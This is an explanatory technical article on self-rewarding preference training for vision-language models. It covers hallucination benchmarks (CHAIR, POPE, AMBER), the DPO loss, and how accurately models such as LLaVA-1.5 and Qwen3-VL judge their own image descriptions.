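# Self-rewarding preference training for vision-language models and its effect on hallucination

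## Hallucination in vision-language models and the self-rewarding loop

Self-rewarding preference training fine-tunes a model using scores that the model gives its own outputs. Researchers have applied it to vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder to describe images and answer questions about them. The model writes several descriptions of one image and scores them, and a training step then makes the highest-scoring description more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. The main aim is to reduce hallucination, in which the model describes things that are not in the image. The method needs few or no human labels and no stronger teacher model. However, a model that misreads an image may also give the misreading a high score.

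### From image to text

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision-language model as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, an alignment network converts those features into input the language model can use, and the language model writes the text. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. They then train the parts together on captioned images, and finally fine-tune the whole model on instructions about images, paired with good answers.

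The text comes out one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, write the probability of the next token as

$$p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the image, $q$ the instruction and $y_{<t}$ everything the model has written so far. All three inputs feed one probability, and nothing in the formula guarantees the image much weight. Take a description that already contains a bus, a city street and some pedestrians. A traffic light is a very ordinary thing to mention next, so those words can get a high probability even if the photograph has no traffic light in it. Researchers call this pull a language prior. Chen and colleagues give a real case: LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many of these experiments use, described a room in detail and added a clock on a wall that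 had none.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared the mistakes of captioning systems with the predictions of two models, one trained to predict objects from the image alone and the other to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One captioning system wrongly described a fork next to a plate of broccoli. For that picture, the image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language-only model ranked "fork" first. Systems that hallucinated more also made mistakes closer to the language-only model's predictions.

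Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four instruction-tuned models. About half of the objects that these models invented were among the ten most frequent in COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects that developers used to build much of the instruction data. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) likewise reports that its baseline model often described a person, cup or bottle in images that contained a dining table but none of those three.

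*NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder by itself on images where the model had hallucinated, and found that the encoder could detect with high accuracy whether the object was present. This is more direct evidence that the encoder worked correctly than frequency counts, which cannot show this alone. For these images, at least, the error seems to arise later, when the language model turns features into words.

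That result covers objects and should not be generalized to everything. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked models yes/no questions about attributes, such as an object's colour or material, and traced the false "yes" answers mainly to the visual signal. The language prior predicted errors about colour but not about material. *DO-Bench* (2026) adds that priors can also lead models to deny objects that are present. Many open models did this more often as the context grew stronger, and cropping the image around the object reduced these denials. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that priors help with high-level reasoning even though they mislead models on questions of plain perception, so developers cannot simply train them away.

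### Measuring hallucination

Object hallucination, the mention of an object that is not in the image, is the easiest kind to count. The standard count is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

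Their example shows how CHAIR_I and CHAIR_S differ. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, a captioning system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption mentions three objects, and one of them, the bench, is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_I is 1/3, or 0.33. CHAIR_S is 1.00 because the only caption in the set mentions an absent object. A second system left out the bench and scored zero on both. On CIDEr, an older measure that compares a caption with human-written ones, the bench caption nevertheless scored higher than the correct one, 0.87 to 0.54.

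A program does the counting by picking out the nouns, mapping synonyms to one of 80 COCO object categories ("player" becomes "person") and checking the result against both the object labels and the captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because people leave objects out of their captions and the labels are narrower than ordinary speech. For example, COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables. Later work usually asks for a long description. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) requests one "in detail" and allows up to 512 tokens. The scores change with the wording of the request and the length of the caption.

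That instability led Li and colleagues to POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which does away with the caption. POPE puts questions of the form "Is there a bench in the image?" and expects yes or no. Half of the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are absent. The absent ones come from three sampling rules:

- random: any absent object;
- popular: absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset;
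- adversarial: absent objects that most often occur together with what the image does contain.

Under the adversarial rule, a street scene without a traffic light would tend to get a question about a traffic light. Papers report accuracy or F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that get a "yes"). F1 can be misleading when a model says yes too often. In the original tests, MultiModal-GPT had an F1 of 66.68 on the random questions, even though its 100% recall and 50.03% accuracy were about what a model gets by saying yes to everything.

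A model can avoid errors in captions by saying very little, and neither CHAIR nor POPE accounts for this. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem with 1,004 images for which annotators listed all visible objects, including background ones such as the floor, as well as absent objects that a model is likely to hallucinate. AMBER uses these lists to compute four scores for each description. Suppose the annotators had listed five things in the telephone picture (woman, phone, coat, wall, pavement) and had put the bench on the list of likely hallucinations. The bench caption would then score as follows.

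- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, is 1/3.
- Hal, which is 1 if the description has any such object and 0 if not, is 1.
- Cover, or coverage, the share of the listed objects that the description mentions, is 2/5.
- Cog, for "cognition", the share of mentioned objects that come from the list of likely inventions, is 1/3.

A caption that read only "A woman" would get a perfect score of zero on CHAIR, Hal and Cog, but its coverage would be only 1/5. This is why *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) reports Hal and coverage together. The first AMBER results show the same trade-off. Qwen-VL hallucinated in 23.6% of its descriptions and covered 49.4% of the objects, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, hallucinated in 30.7% and covered 67.1%. Cog is the score most directly tied to language priors, since it separately counts plausible objects that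 the model invented.

AMBER's CHAIR and the CHAIR_I of COCO studies are calculated differently, so they are not interchangeable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER computes a score for each description and then averages the scores, while the COCO version pools all objects from all captions before dividing. A short caption with one error therefore counts for more in AMBER. AMBER also includes yes/no questions about attributes and about contact between objects.

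### The preference loss

Most of the methods in this field change the model's weights with direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older recipe trains a separate reward model on human comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under this objective has a closed form, so that one can write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. The expression includes a sum over every possible response, which nobody can afford to compute, but the sum is the same for any two responses to one prompt and drops out when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss on preference pairs:

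$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which for a vision-language model includes the image. The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model from before this round of training.

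The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the chosen response is under the model than under the reference copy, and $\rho(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected response. The difference between their logarithms, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin by which training has favoured the chosen response. The function $\sigma$ turns this margin into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the chosen response is preferred. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference copy, since with a small $\beta$ the model has to move further from the copy to reach the same margin. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as a constraint built into the loss through the reference model.

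At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the chosen response 148 times more probable and the rejected one 148 times less probable. The margin is then 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. For a response of 100 tokens to become 148 times more probable, each token needs to become only about 5% more probable.

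The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model, judged by these ratios, ranks in the opposite order to the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate. The weighting follows the label even when the label is wrong. If the chosen description includes an invented traffic light and the rejected one does not, the loss makes the traffic light more probable, and it gives the most weight to pairs where the model favours the accurate description. The effect on hallucination therefore depends on who or what labels the pairs.

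### The four-step loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the model label them. They worked with text only, and their model was Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta. One round goes like this:

1. The model generates several responses to a prompt. Yuan and colleagues sampled four, with enough randomness that the responses differed.
2. The same model scores each response. It receives a grading prompt that awards up to five points, one at a time, for things like relevance, completeness and clarity. Because the grades varied from one run to the next, the researchers took the average of three.
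3. The response with the highest score becomes the chosen half of a preference pair and the one with the lowest score the rejected half. Ties go in the bin.
4. DPO updates the model on these pairs. The updated model then returns to step 1, now as both writer and judge.

Yuan and colleagues introduced a method in which the model's grading changed during training along with its responses. Earlier versions of iterative DPO had kept a fixed external reward model, whose quality limited the whole process. Yuan and colleagues hoped that as the model got better at following instructions, it would also get better at grading, since grading is itself an instruction to follow.

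The results partly confirmed this. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained on the first round of self-generated pairs beat its predecessor 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, with the rest tied. After the next round, the new model won 47.7% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 12.5%. The model's grades also agreed more closely with human rankings. Before starting the loop, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only the grading examples whose rankings agreed with the human ones. The loop did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning, which they took as a sign that the training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. They expected the gains to level off in practice.

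*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical treatment of the loop, replaces the grading prompt with the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to its own response. This score takes little compute and is easier to analyse. It is also a little worrying for images, because language habits can raise the probability, and so the score, of a response that mentions an object missing from the image.

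### Feedback from outside the model

Before researchers tried the loop on images, they took their preference pairs from people or from stronger models. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators correct the hallucinated segments of about 1,400 responses, then used the corrected text as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. In human evaluation, the share of responses with an object hallucination fell from 33.6% for Muffin, the model whose responses they had corrected, to 21.9% for RLHF-V. Objects made up only 41.2% of the corrections, so a count like CHAIR would have missed more than half of what the annotators fixed. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, replaced the annotators with GPT-4V. They collected 80,000 instructions, had four models from a pool of twelve answer each one, and asked GPT-4V to rate the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to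 the image and ethics. They used the resulting dataset, VLFeedback, to train Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, introduced POVID, which used 17,000 existing answers as the chosen responses. To make the rejected ones, GPT-4V inserted plausible errors into these answers, such as fishing poles in a boat that had none. In a second stage, they added noise to the image so that the model relied on language patterns it had learned, and used its output as further rejected text.

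These methods worked, at least by the measures above. In the POVID paper's comparison, training LLaVA-1.5 on VLFeedback lowered CHAIR_S from 66.8 to 56.3, although the POPE score fell from 85.90 to 83.72. The case for doing without outside feedback therefore needs a reason other than the failure of these methods.

The usual argument for replacing human annotators with a model is that human correction is slow and expensive. The *Silkie* team considered human ranking infeasible at the scale they wanted. GPT-4V was a reasonable substitute, agreeing with human annotators 83.1% of the time on a sample of 100 comparisons. However, Yu and colleagues found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's own responses. In the *Silkie* ratings, GPT-4V gave its own answers an average of 4.59 out of 5 for visual faithfulness, compared with 3.63 for the next best model, and the paper warns that the annotator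 may favour its own style.

Another argument for training a model on its own descriptions is that they stay within the range of what it would say anyway, while a stronger model's may not. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model, write detailed image descriptions and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on them. The student's POPE score fell below its original 85.87, and it fell further as the number of descriptions rose from 2,500 to 10,000. Its CHAIR and Cog scores on AMBER also got worse. Their explanation is that the teacher mentions small details the student cannot make out, such as a mouse beside a laptop, so the student learns to produce such details without a visual basis. This is a good reason to be careful with captions from a stronger model. It is weaker evidence against VLFeedback or RLHF-V, because the experiment trained the student to imitate the teacher's text and did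 not train it on preferences between responses.

The judge used by Yuan and colleagues needed only the prompt and the response, both of which are text. Even with text, the lack of progress in mathematics suggests that self-grading does little where the model lacks the underlying ability. A judge of image descriptions must also check the picture, and it does so through the same encoder and language model that produced the description. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) was an early adaptation of the full loop to images. It points out that the poor match between image and text affects the judging as well as the writing.

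How much this matters probably depends on where the mistake came from. If the preceding words led the model to mention a traffic light, a direct question about traffic lights removes those words, and the model may well answer correctly. If the encoder's features already indicate a traffic light, the judge uses the same features and has little basis for a different answer. How often, then, does a model catch its own mistakes when it scores its own description?

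## How a model judges its own description, and how often it is right

How often a model judges its own description correctly depends partly on the kind of judgement it is asked for. Researchers have used four kinds: the probability of a sentence, a choice between two responses, a choice guided by visual criteria, and a yes/no question about one object. All four can be illustrated with a description that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for a COCO photograph of a kitchen, printed in *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026). In the description, a man leans against a refrigerator that holds bottles and a bowl, a microwave stands on the left, and a cup sits near the centre. COCO's labels list only a person, a refrigerator and a bottle, so the bowl, the microwave and the cup count as hallucinations.

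### The probability of the sentence

The cheapest score is the probability of a sentence under the model that wrote it. The model computes a probability for every token as it writes, and for a sentence $s$ of $T$ tokens these combine as

$$\log p(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is again the image, $q$ the instruction and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. The sum puts long sentences at a disadvantage. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a sentence of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.11 and a sentence of 20 tokens has one of 0.01. Researchers therefore correct for length, for example by averaging the logarithms. Chen and colleagues divide the probability by a power of the sentence's length. They use the result only to decide which sentences their search should explore first, and leave the detection of hallucinations to other scores.

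A low probability can reveal a word that was surprising given everything before it. It would probably miss a hallucinated microwave in a kitchen, because the language prior that makes the model likely to mention a microwave there also raises the word's probability. A word's probability can also fall for harmless reasons. If a model splits its probability between "cup" and "mug", each word gets a lower probability, whether or not the photograph has a cup in it.

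### A choice between two responses

One can instead show the model the image and two of its own captions and ask which is better. If a second caption of the kitchen leaves out the microwave but keeps the bowl and the cup, the correct answer is the second caption. This comparison needs no numerical scale, since DPO uses only the order of the two captions. Because the model wrote both, a general bias towards its own writing gives neither an advantage.

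The verdict covers whole captions, though, so it gives no information about the bowl and the cup, which appear in both. If the second caption also described the man as sitting on the floor, the model would have to weigh that mistake against the microwave in a single verdict. If the prompt only asks which caption is better, the model can also choose by length or format.

### A critic prompt with visual criteria

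Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, wrote a more specific prompt to deal with this last problem. Their method, SIMA, has LLaVA-1.5 answer each question about an image twice, once by always taking the most probable next token and once by random sampling. The same model then picks the better answer according to three criteria:

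- the accuracy of the objects, including whether the answer mentions extra ones;
- the accuracy of the relationships between objects;
- the accuracy of the objects' attributes.

The model sees two worked examples in the prompt and must write a short comparison before giving its verdict. For the kitchen caption, the criteria would cover whether the man is leaning against the refrigerator, which a list of objects cannot show. Wang and colleagues report that the criteria made the model's verdicts considerably more accurate.

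However, the SIMA critic is also given a reference answer, and all three criteria require comparing the responses with it. The 17,000 prompts come from LLaVA's instruction data, where each question has an answer, and the researchers argue that using these answers is reasonable because the model has already trained on them. That supports their claim that SIMA needs no additional data, but it makes the critic's task much easier. If the reference describes a man, a refrigerator and some bottles, the critic can reject the microwave by comparing the two texts, without using the photograph. It may also penalize an object that is really there, since it is instructed to prefer responses with as few objects as possible that the reference does not mention.

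On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SIMA lowered CHAIR_S from 50.8 to 40.9 and CHAIR_I from 11.7 to 10.4. The drops on the 13B model were smaller, from 48.6 to 45.8 and from 10.8 to 10.6. The researchers also ran DPO with the reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, which lowered CHAIR_S only to 47.3 on the 7B model. The reference answers were therefore more useful for ranking the model's own responses than as responses to learn from. This fits the argument that a model learns better from descriptions it could produce itself. But none of these results measures how well LLaVA-1.5 judges without a reference. The hallucination results also include no coverage score, so part of the drop could come from captions that mention less.

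### A yes/no question about one object

A self-check asks about one object at a time and needs no reference. For the kitchen, the questions would include "Is there a microwave in this image?" Before the model answers, it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Wang and Lai turn the logits for "yes" and "no" into one probability:

$$p = \frac{A}{A + B}, \qquad A = e^{\ell(\text{Yes})} + e^{\ell(\text{yes})}, \qquad B = e^{\ell(\text{No})} + e^{\ell(\text{no})}$$

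Here $\ell$ is the logit of a token, $A$ combines the two spellings of "yes", and $B$ combines those of "no". The formula excludes every other token, so $p$ is the share of "yes" among the yes and no answers only. If "Yes" has a logit of 12, "No" has a logit of 14, and the lower-case spellings contribute almost nothing, $p$ is 0.12.

The self-check can catch the microwave even if the rest of the caption is correct, and it gives a number that can be averaged or ranked. It cannot judge whether the man is leaning or standing, and it misses errors in the number of objects. In another example from Wang and Lai, the caption described bottles scattered around a table when only one was visible, and the bottles passed the check because the picture did contain a bottle. A question about a whole phrase can cover such details, but it gives one answer for several claims. Neither kind of question detects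 what a caption leaves out, which is also a weakness of CHAIR.

### How often the self-check is right

Wang and Lai had LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B describe 1,000 COCO images and 160 AMBER images. They then asked each model about every object it had mentioned, showing it only the image and the question, and counted a probability below 0.5 as a denial. LLaVA-1.5-7B denied 62% of its hallucinated objects on COCO and 58% on AMBER. Qwen3-VL-8B, the more capable model, did no better on COCO, at 62%, and worse on AMBER, at 44%. These two models and two others, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, mistakenly denied only 1% to 9% of real objects.

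How reliable an answer is also depends on how many of the objects are real. If the model is asked about 100 hallucinated and 300 real objects, close to the ratio in LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions, a denial rate of 62% means it rejects 62 of the hallucinated objects and affirms 38. It also rejects between 3 and 27 of the real ones, if its error rate is within the range above. A "yes" is then right about 88% of the time, compared with 75% for an object the model merely mentioned in a caption. A "no" is right between 70% and 95% of the time.

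The probabilities carry more information than the yes-or-no answers alone. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real object gets a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Suppose the model gave 0.99 to the person and 0.90 to the bottle, which are in the photograph, and 0.95 to the bowl and 0.20 to the cup, which are not. The real object has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, all except the bottle and the bowl, so AUROC is 0.75. In the experiment, AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.90 on COCO and 0.94 on AMBER, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it was 0.94 on COCO and 0.95 on AMBER.

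A model can order objects well and still affirm 38% to 56% of its hallucinations because AUROC ignores where "yes" turns into "no". If the model gave the bowl a 0.95 probability of "yes" and every real object 0.99, its answer about the bowl would be wrong, but the order would still be perfect. This is encouraging for preference training, which needs an order. However, the order is less reliable among objects with similar probabilities, and those of affirmed hallucinations overlap with those of real objects. When Wang and Lai grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO objects by similar probabilities of "yes", AUROC within the groups ranged from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.77.

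The check also gets worse towards the end of a caption, where hallucinations are more common. Averaged over both datasets, hallucinations made up 3% to 8% of the objects in the first third of the captions, depending on the model, and 21% to 41% in the last third. In every case, AUROC was lower in the last fifth than in the first. A single threshold for the whole caption, set to reject 35% of all objects, wrongly rejected 5–18% of real objects in the first fifth and 30–50% in the last. A judge of this kind will therefore tend to favour captions that stop early.

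Wang and Lai also tested why the separate question helps. If the caption's words mislead the model, putting them back before the question should bring the errors back. When they did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, only 14% to 24% of the denied hallucinations flipped to "yes", and AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.027. So the preceding text explains some of the errors that the model makes and then denies, but apparently not most of them. Asking about one particular object seems to make much of the difference by itself. Wang and Lai are cautious about this result because the test changed the format of the conversation as well as its content.

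### Why one threshold does not fit every model

These probabilities are not comparable across models, so rejecting every object below a fixed value, such as 0.9, would filter some models more strictly than others. To reject 35% of the objects, Wang and Lai had to set the threshold at 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and at 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which gives most objects a probability very close to 1. A threshold tuned on LLaVA would let through many of Qwen's hallucinations.

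With Qwen3-VL-8B, many probabilities are so close to 1 that ordinary single precision cannot distinguish them, and 55% of the stored AMBER objects tied at exactly 1. As a result, a threshold meant to refuse half of the objects would have refused 90.7% of them. In double precision, which keeps more digits, it would have refused 49.5%. Averaging such probabilities to choose between two captions poses a similar problem, because the averages may differ only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

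CLOSE, short for "Calibrated Label-free Online Self-Evaluating verifier", replaces the probabilities with ranks. It stores objects from earlier images and ranks each new object's risk against theirs. At a target refusal rate of 20%, it refuses an object if its risk is higher than that of 80% of the stored ones. It updates this threshold every ten images. Over 18 test runs, the actual refusal rate stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the target.

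This fixes how many objects the program refuses, not how many errors it makes. About 26% of the objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions were hallucinated, so at a refusal rate of 50%, even a perfect judge would have to refuse many real objects.

### Finding errors that the model affirms

Lowering the threshold does not help with a bowl that gets the same probability as a real bottle. For these cases, CLOSE has a second judge, which reads the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Wang and Lai trained it without human labels, starting from four signals:

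- image dependence, or how much the hidden state changes when a plain grey picture replaces the image (a small change suggests that the word owes little to the image);
- novelty, or how much the state differs from the ten most similar ones stored from other images;
- drift, or how far the text has moved away from the features of the image since the caption began;
- hesitation, or how widely the model spread its probability over different words just before it wrote this one.

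The researchers ranked the objects on each signal and added up the ranks. They labelled the riskiest 12.5% "hallucinated" and the safest 50% "real", and left out the rest. They then trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the hidden state in a middle layer. Over ten further rounds, the classifier trained on new labels that combined its own ranking with the original signals. It needed only 100 to 200 images to start with. The training used no ground-truth labels, although the researchers used labelled images to choose the layers and other settings.

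CLOSE combines the two judges by rank:

$$r = 0.7\,R(1-p) + 0.3\,R(s)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes", $s$ is the classifier's score and $R$ is the rank in the memory on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a hallucinated bowl and a real bottle both have a self-check rank of 0.5, while the classifier ranks the bowl at 0.95 and the bottle at 0.30. The bowl's risk is then 0.64 and the bottle's 0.44, and a threshold between them separates the two.

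The classifier catches errors that the self-check misses. Across four models and two datasets, it placed 68% to 82% of the affirmed hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of objects, compared with 17% to 29% of the affirmed real objects. The hidden states therefore contain information about the error that does not reach the model's answer. The practical gain was modest. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions, AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.919. At the same number of refusals, the combined judge let through 22 fewer hallucinations on the 1,000 COCO images, summed over four models; Qwen3-VL-8B alone had produced 651. On AMBER the difference was 8, which could be chance.

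### The self-check without any training

Training a model on its own verdicts relies on judgement the model already has. Comparing this training with simply enforcing the verdicts while the model writes would show what the training adds. CLOSE enforces them this way, without changing the model's weights.

Whenever the model mentions a new kind of object, the program pauses to judge it. If the program rejects the object, it deletes the word, bans its usual spellings and lets the model continue. After repeated rejections in one sentence, it goes back to the start of the noun phrase, and eventually ends or deletes the sentence. It also uses a table of related words to catch other ways of writing the same object, which proved necessary when LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote "bowel" in the kitchen caption after the program rejected the bowl.

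The table below gives the results on 500 COCO images. Without the check, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned 1,232 real objects and Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned 1,212. Real objects lost are those in the original captions that are missing from the new ones.

| Model and judge | Refusal rate | CHAIR_S | Hallucinated objects | Real objects lost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no check | – | 50.0 | 431 | 0 | 80.1% |
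| Self-check only | 20% | 30.6 | 210 | 76 | 76.4% |
| Combined judge | 20% | 29.2 | 183 | 50 | 77.8% |
| Combined judge | 30% | 16.2 | 92 | 144 | 71.7% |
| Combined judge | 40% | 6.6 | 35 | 276 | 63.0% |
| Self-check only | 50% | 4.4 | 23 | 425 | 53.3% |
| Combined judge | 50% | 3.6 | 19 | 412 | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no check | – | 57.8 | 440 | 0 | 78.8% |
| Self-check only | 20% | 33.8 | 203 | 58 | 75.7% |
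| Combined judge | 20% | 31.8 | 192 | 47 | 76.2% |
| Combined judge | 28% | 27.8 | 160 | 104 | 72.3% |
| Self-check only | 35% | 25.4 | 143 | 199 | 66.1% |
| Combined judge | 35% | 24.4 | 137 | 189 | 66.7% |

The Qwen3-VL-8B figures look worse than they are, because 127 of its 440 hallucinated objects are miscounts by the CHAIR program.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the self-check alone reduced CHAIR_S from 50.0 to 30.6 and lost 6% of the real objects. SIMA's training reduced it from 50.8 to 40.9 on the same model. Enforcing the model's existing judgement therefore had about twice the effect, though the comparison is rough because the images differ. A 10-point drop in CHAIR_S after self-rewarding training may only mean that the model has learned to apply some of the judgements it could already make when prompted, so it is no evidence that the model's visual perception has improved.

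As refusals increase, the number of real objects lost for each hallucinated object removed rises quickly. With the combined judge on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first 20% of refusals removed 248 hallucinated objects and 50 real ones. Going from 20% to 30% removed another 91 hallucinated objects and 94 real ones, and going from 40% to 50% removed 16 hallucinated objects and 136 real ones.

This control needs careful interpretation, partly because its deletion rules account for some of the reduction in hallucinations. In a test with the combined judge on 100 COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's original captions had 95 hallucinated objects. The full set of rules left 9 of them, while deleting and banning only the refused word left 40. The program also checks exactly the objects that the benchmark counts, which gives it an advantage over methods that do not know the list. On 500 AMBER images, Qwen3-VL-8B replaced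 some refused objects with others that were not on the list, and its unlisted hallucinations rose from 153 to 210. Using a much larger vocabulary solved this and cut all hallucinations from 312 to 9, but it also removed 24% of the real objects. For these counts, two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 looked at the images and judged every noun.

Training also has advantages that the table does not show. A trained model needs no extra questions when it writes, whereas the self-check at a 20% refusal rate made LLaVA-1.5-7B take 1.14 times as long. Training can also change how a model answers questions. With CLOSE, all 8,910 POPE answers stayed the same for both models, because "yes" or "no" names no object to check. If a self-trained model does better on POPE, the self-check during generation cannot explain the improvement.

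### Self-reward at the start of each phrase

In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also apply a model's judgement while it writes, but their method, PSRD (Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding), works on phrases. They split 500 captions written by LLaVA-1.5-7B into short units of meaning, mainly at punctuation marks and conjunctions, and found that hallucinations were most frequent at the start of a unit, where the model selects the next thing to describe.

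To collect examples, the researchers had the model caption COCO images under normal conditions, with noise added to the image, and with a prompt that invited plausible additions. LLaVA-1.5-7B then judged each phrase against the clean image, with instructions to answer "Yes" only if the objects, quantities, positions and attributes were all correct. Unlike the question "Is there a microwave?", this check can catch a phrase that puts a real microwave on the wrong side of the kitchen. However, a "No" does not show which part of the phrase is wrong.

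Asking the full model about every phrase during generation would be slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore used its verdicts to train a smaller judge based on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The training data comprised about 400,000 phrases that LLaVA-1.5-7B had accepted and 40,000 that it had rejected. One of the three parts of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max(0,\; c^- - c^+ + 0.3)\; p^+ p^-$$

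where $c^+$ is the match between the image and an accepted phrase, and $c^-$ is the match for a rejected phrase about the same image. The loss is zero once the accepted phrase leads by at least 0.3. The factors $p^+$ and $p^-$ are LLaVA's confidence in its two verdicts. A pair with a confidence of 0.9 on both sides gets a weight of 0.81, and a pair with 0.6 on both sides gets 0.36. Without these weights, AMBER's CHAIR score was 4.7 instead of 3.9, so they do filter out some bad labels. They cannot filter out confident mistakes, which get the largest weights.

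During generation, PSRD tries up to five first words for a phrase and accepts the result if the small judge scores it above a threshold. If all of them fail, it penalizes words that are also likely when the model is given a distorted image, and increases the penalty step by step. When the intervention instead began at a random point in the first half of the phrase, 33.6% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 20.1% for the normal method.

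On AMBER, PSRD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score from 7.8 to 3.9 and its Hal score from 36.4 to 20.1, but coverage also fell, from 51.0 to 48.2. On Object HalBench, another captioning test, CHAIR_S fell from 46.3 to 10.1. Coverage fell further on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from 55.8 to 45.3, but rose from 46.4 to 47.8 on InstructBLIP-7B and from 49.4 to 52.0 on LLaVA-1.5-13B. With the settings that reduced hallucination most, PSRD took about four times as long as M3ID, an earlier method that intervenes during generation.

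These results also serve as a control for training. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SENA, which fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B on data the model generates itself, had a Hal of 20.5 and a coverage of 49.4, almost the same as PSRD. At a 20% refusal rate, the combined judge in CLOSE did better than both, with a Hal of 9.6 and a coverage of 50.3, though it benefited from AMBER's own object list.

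Zhang and colleagues checked 3,407 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's phrase verdicts against AMBER's evaluation program and found an accuracy of 87.4%. The reported precision of 90.1% and recall of 89.4% imply that always giving the more common answer would have scored about 62%. These figures also imply that the model caught between 84% and 89% of the hallucinated phrases, depending on which class the researchers counted as positive. In CLOSE, the same model denied only 58% to 62% of hallucinated objects. The stricter question may explain part of the gap. The way PSRD provokes errors may also contribute. If noise in the image causes a mistake and the judge then sees the clean image, the cause is gone, whereas a model judging an ordinary caption sees the same image as before.

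Not every model judges well enough to supply its own reward. Zhang and colleagues found that InstructBLIP-7B was poor at detecting its own hallucinations, and that a small judge trained on LLaVA-NeXT-7B's verdicts brought little improvement, so they used the judge trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B's verdicts for both models. With this reward from a different model, InstructBLIP-7B's CHAIR score fell from 8.4 to 4.4.

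Training CLIP on LLaVA's verdicts made it a better judge. When the researchers used an ordinary CLIP model instead, the CHAIR score on AMBER rose from 7.8 to 8.7 and coverage fell from 51.0 to 41.7.

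## Correcting the self-score with image-text similarity

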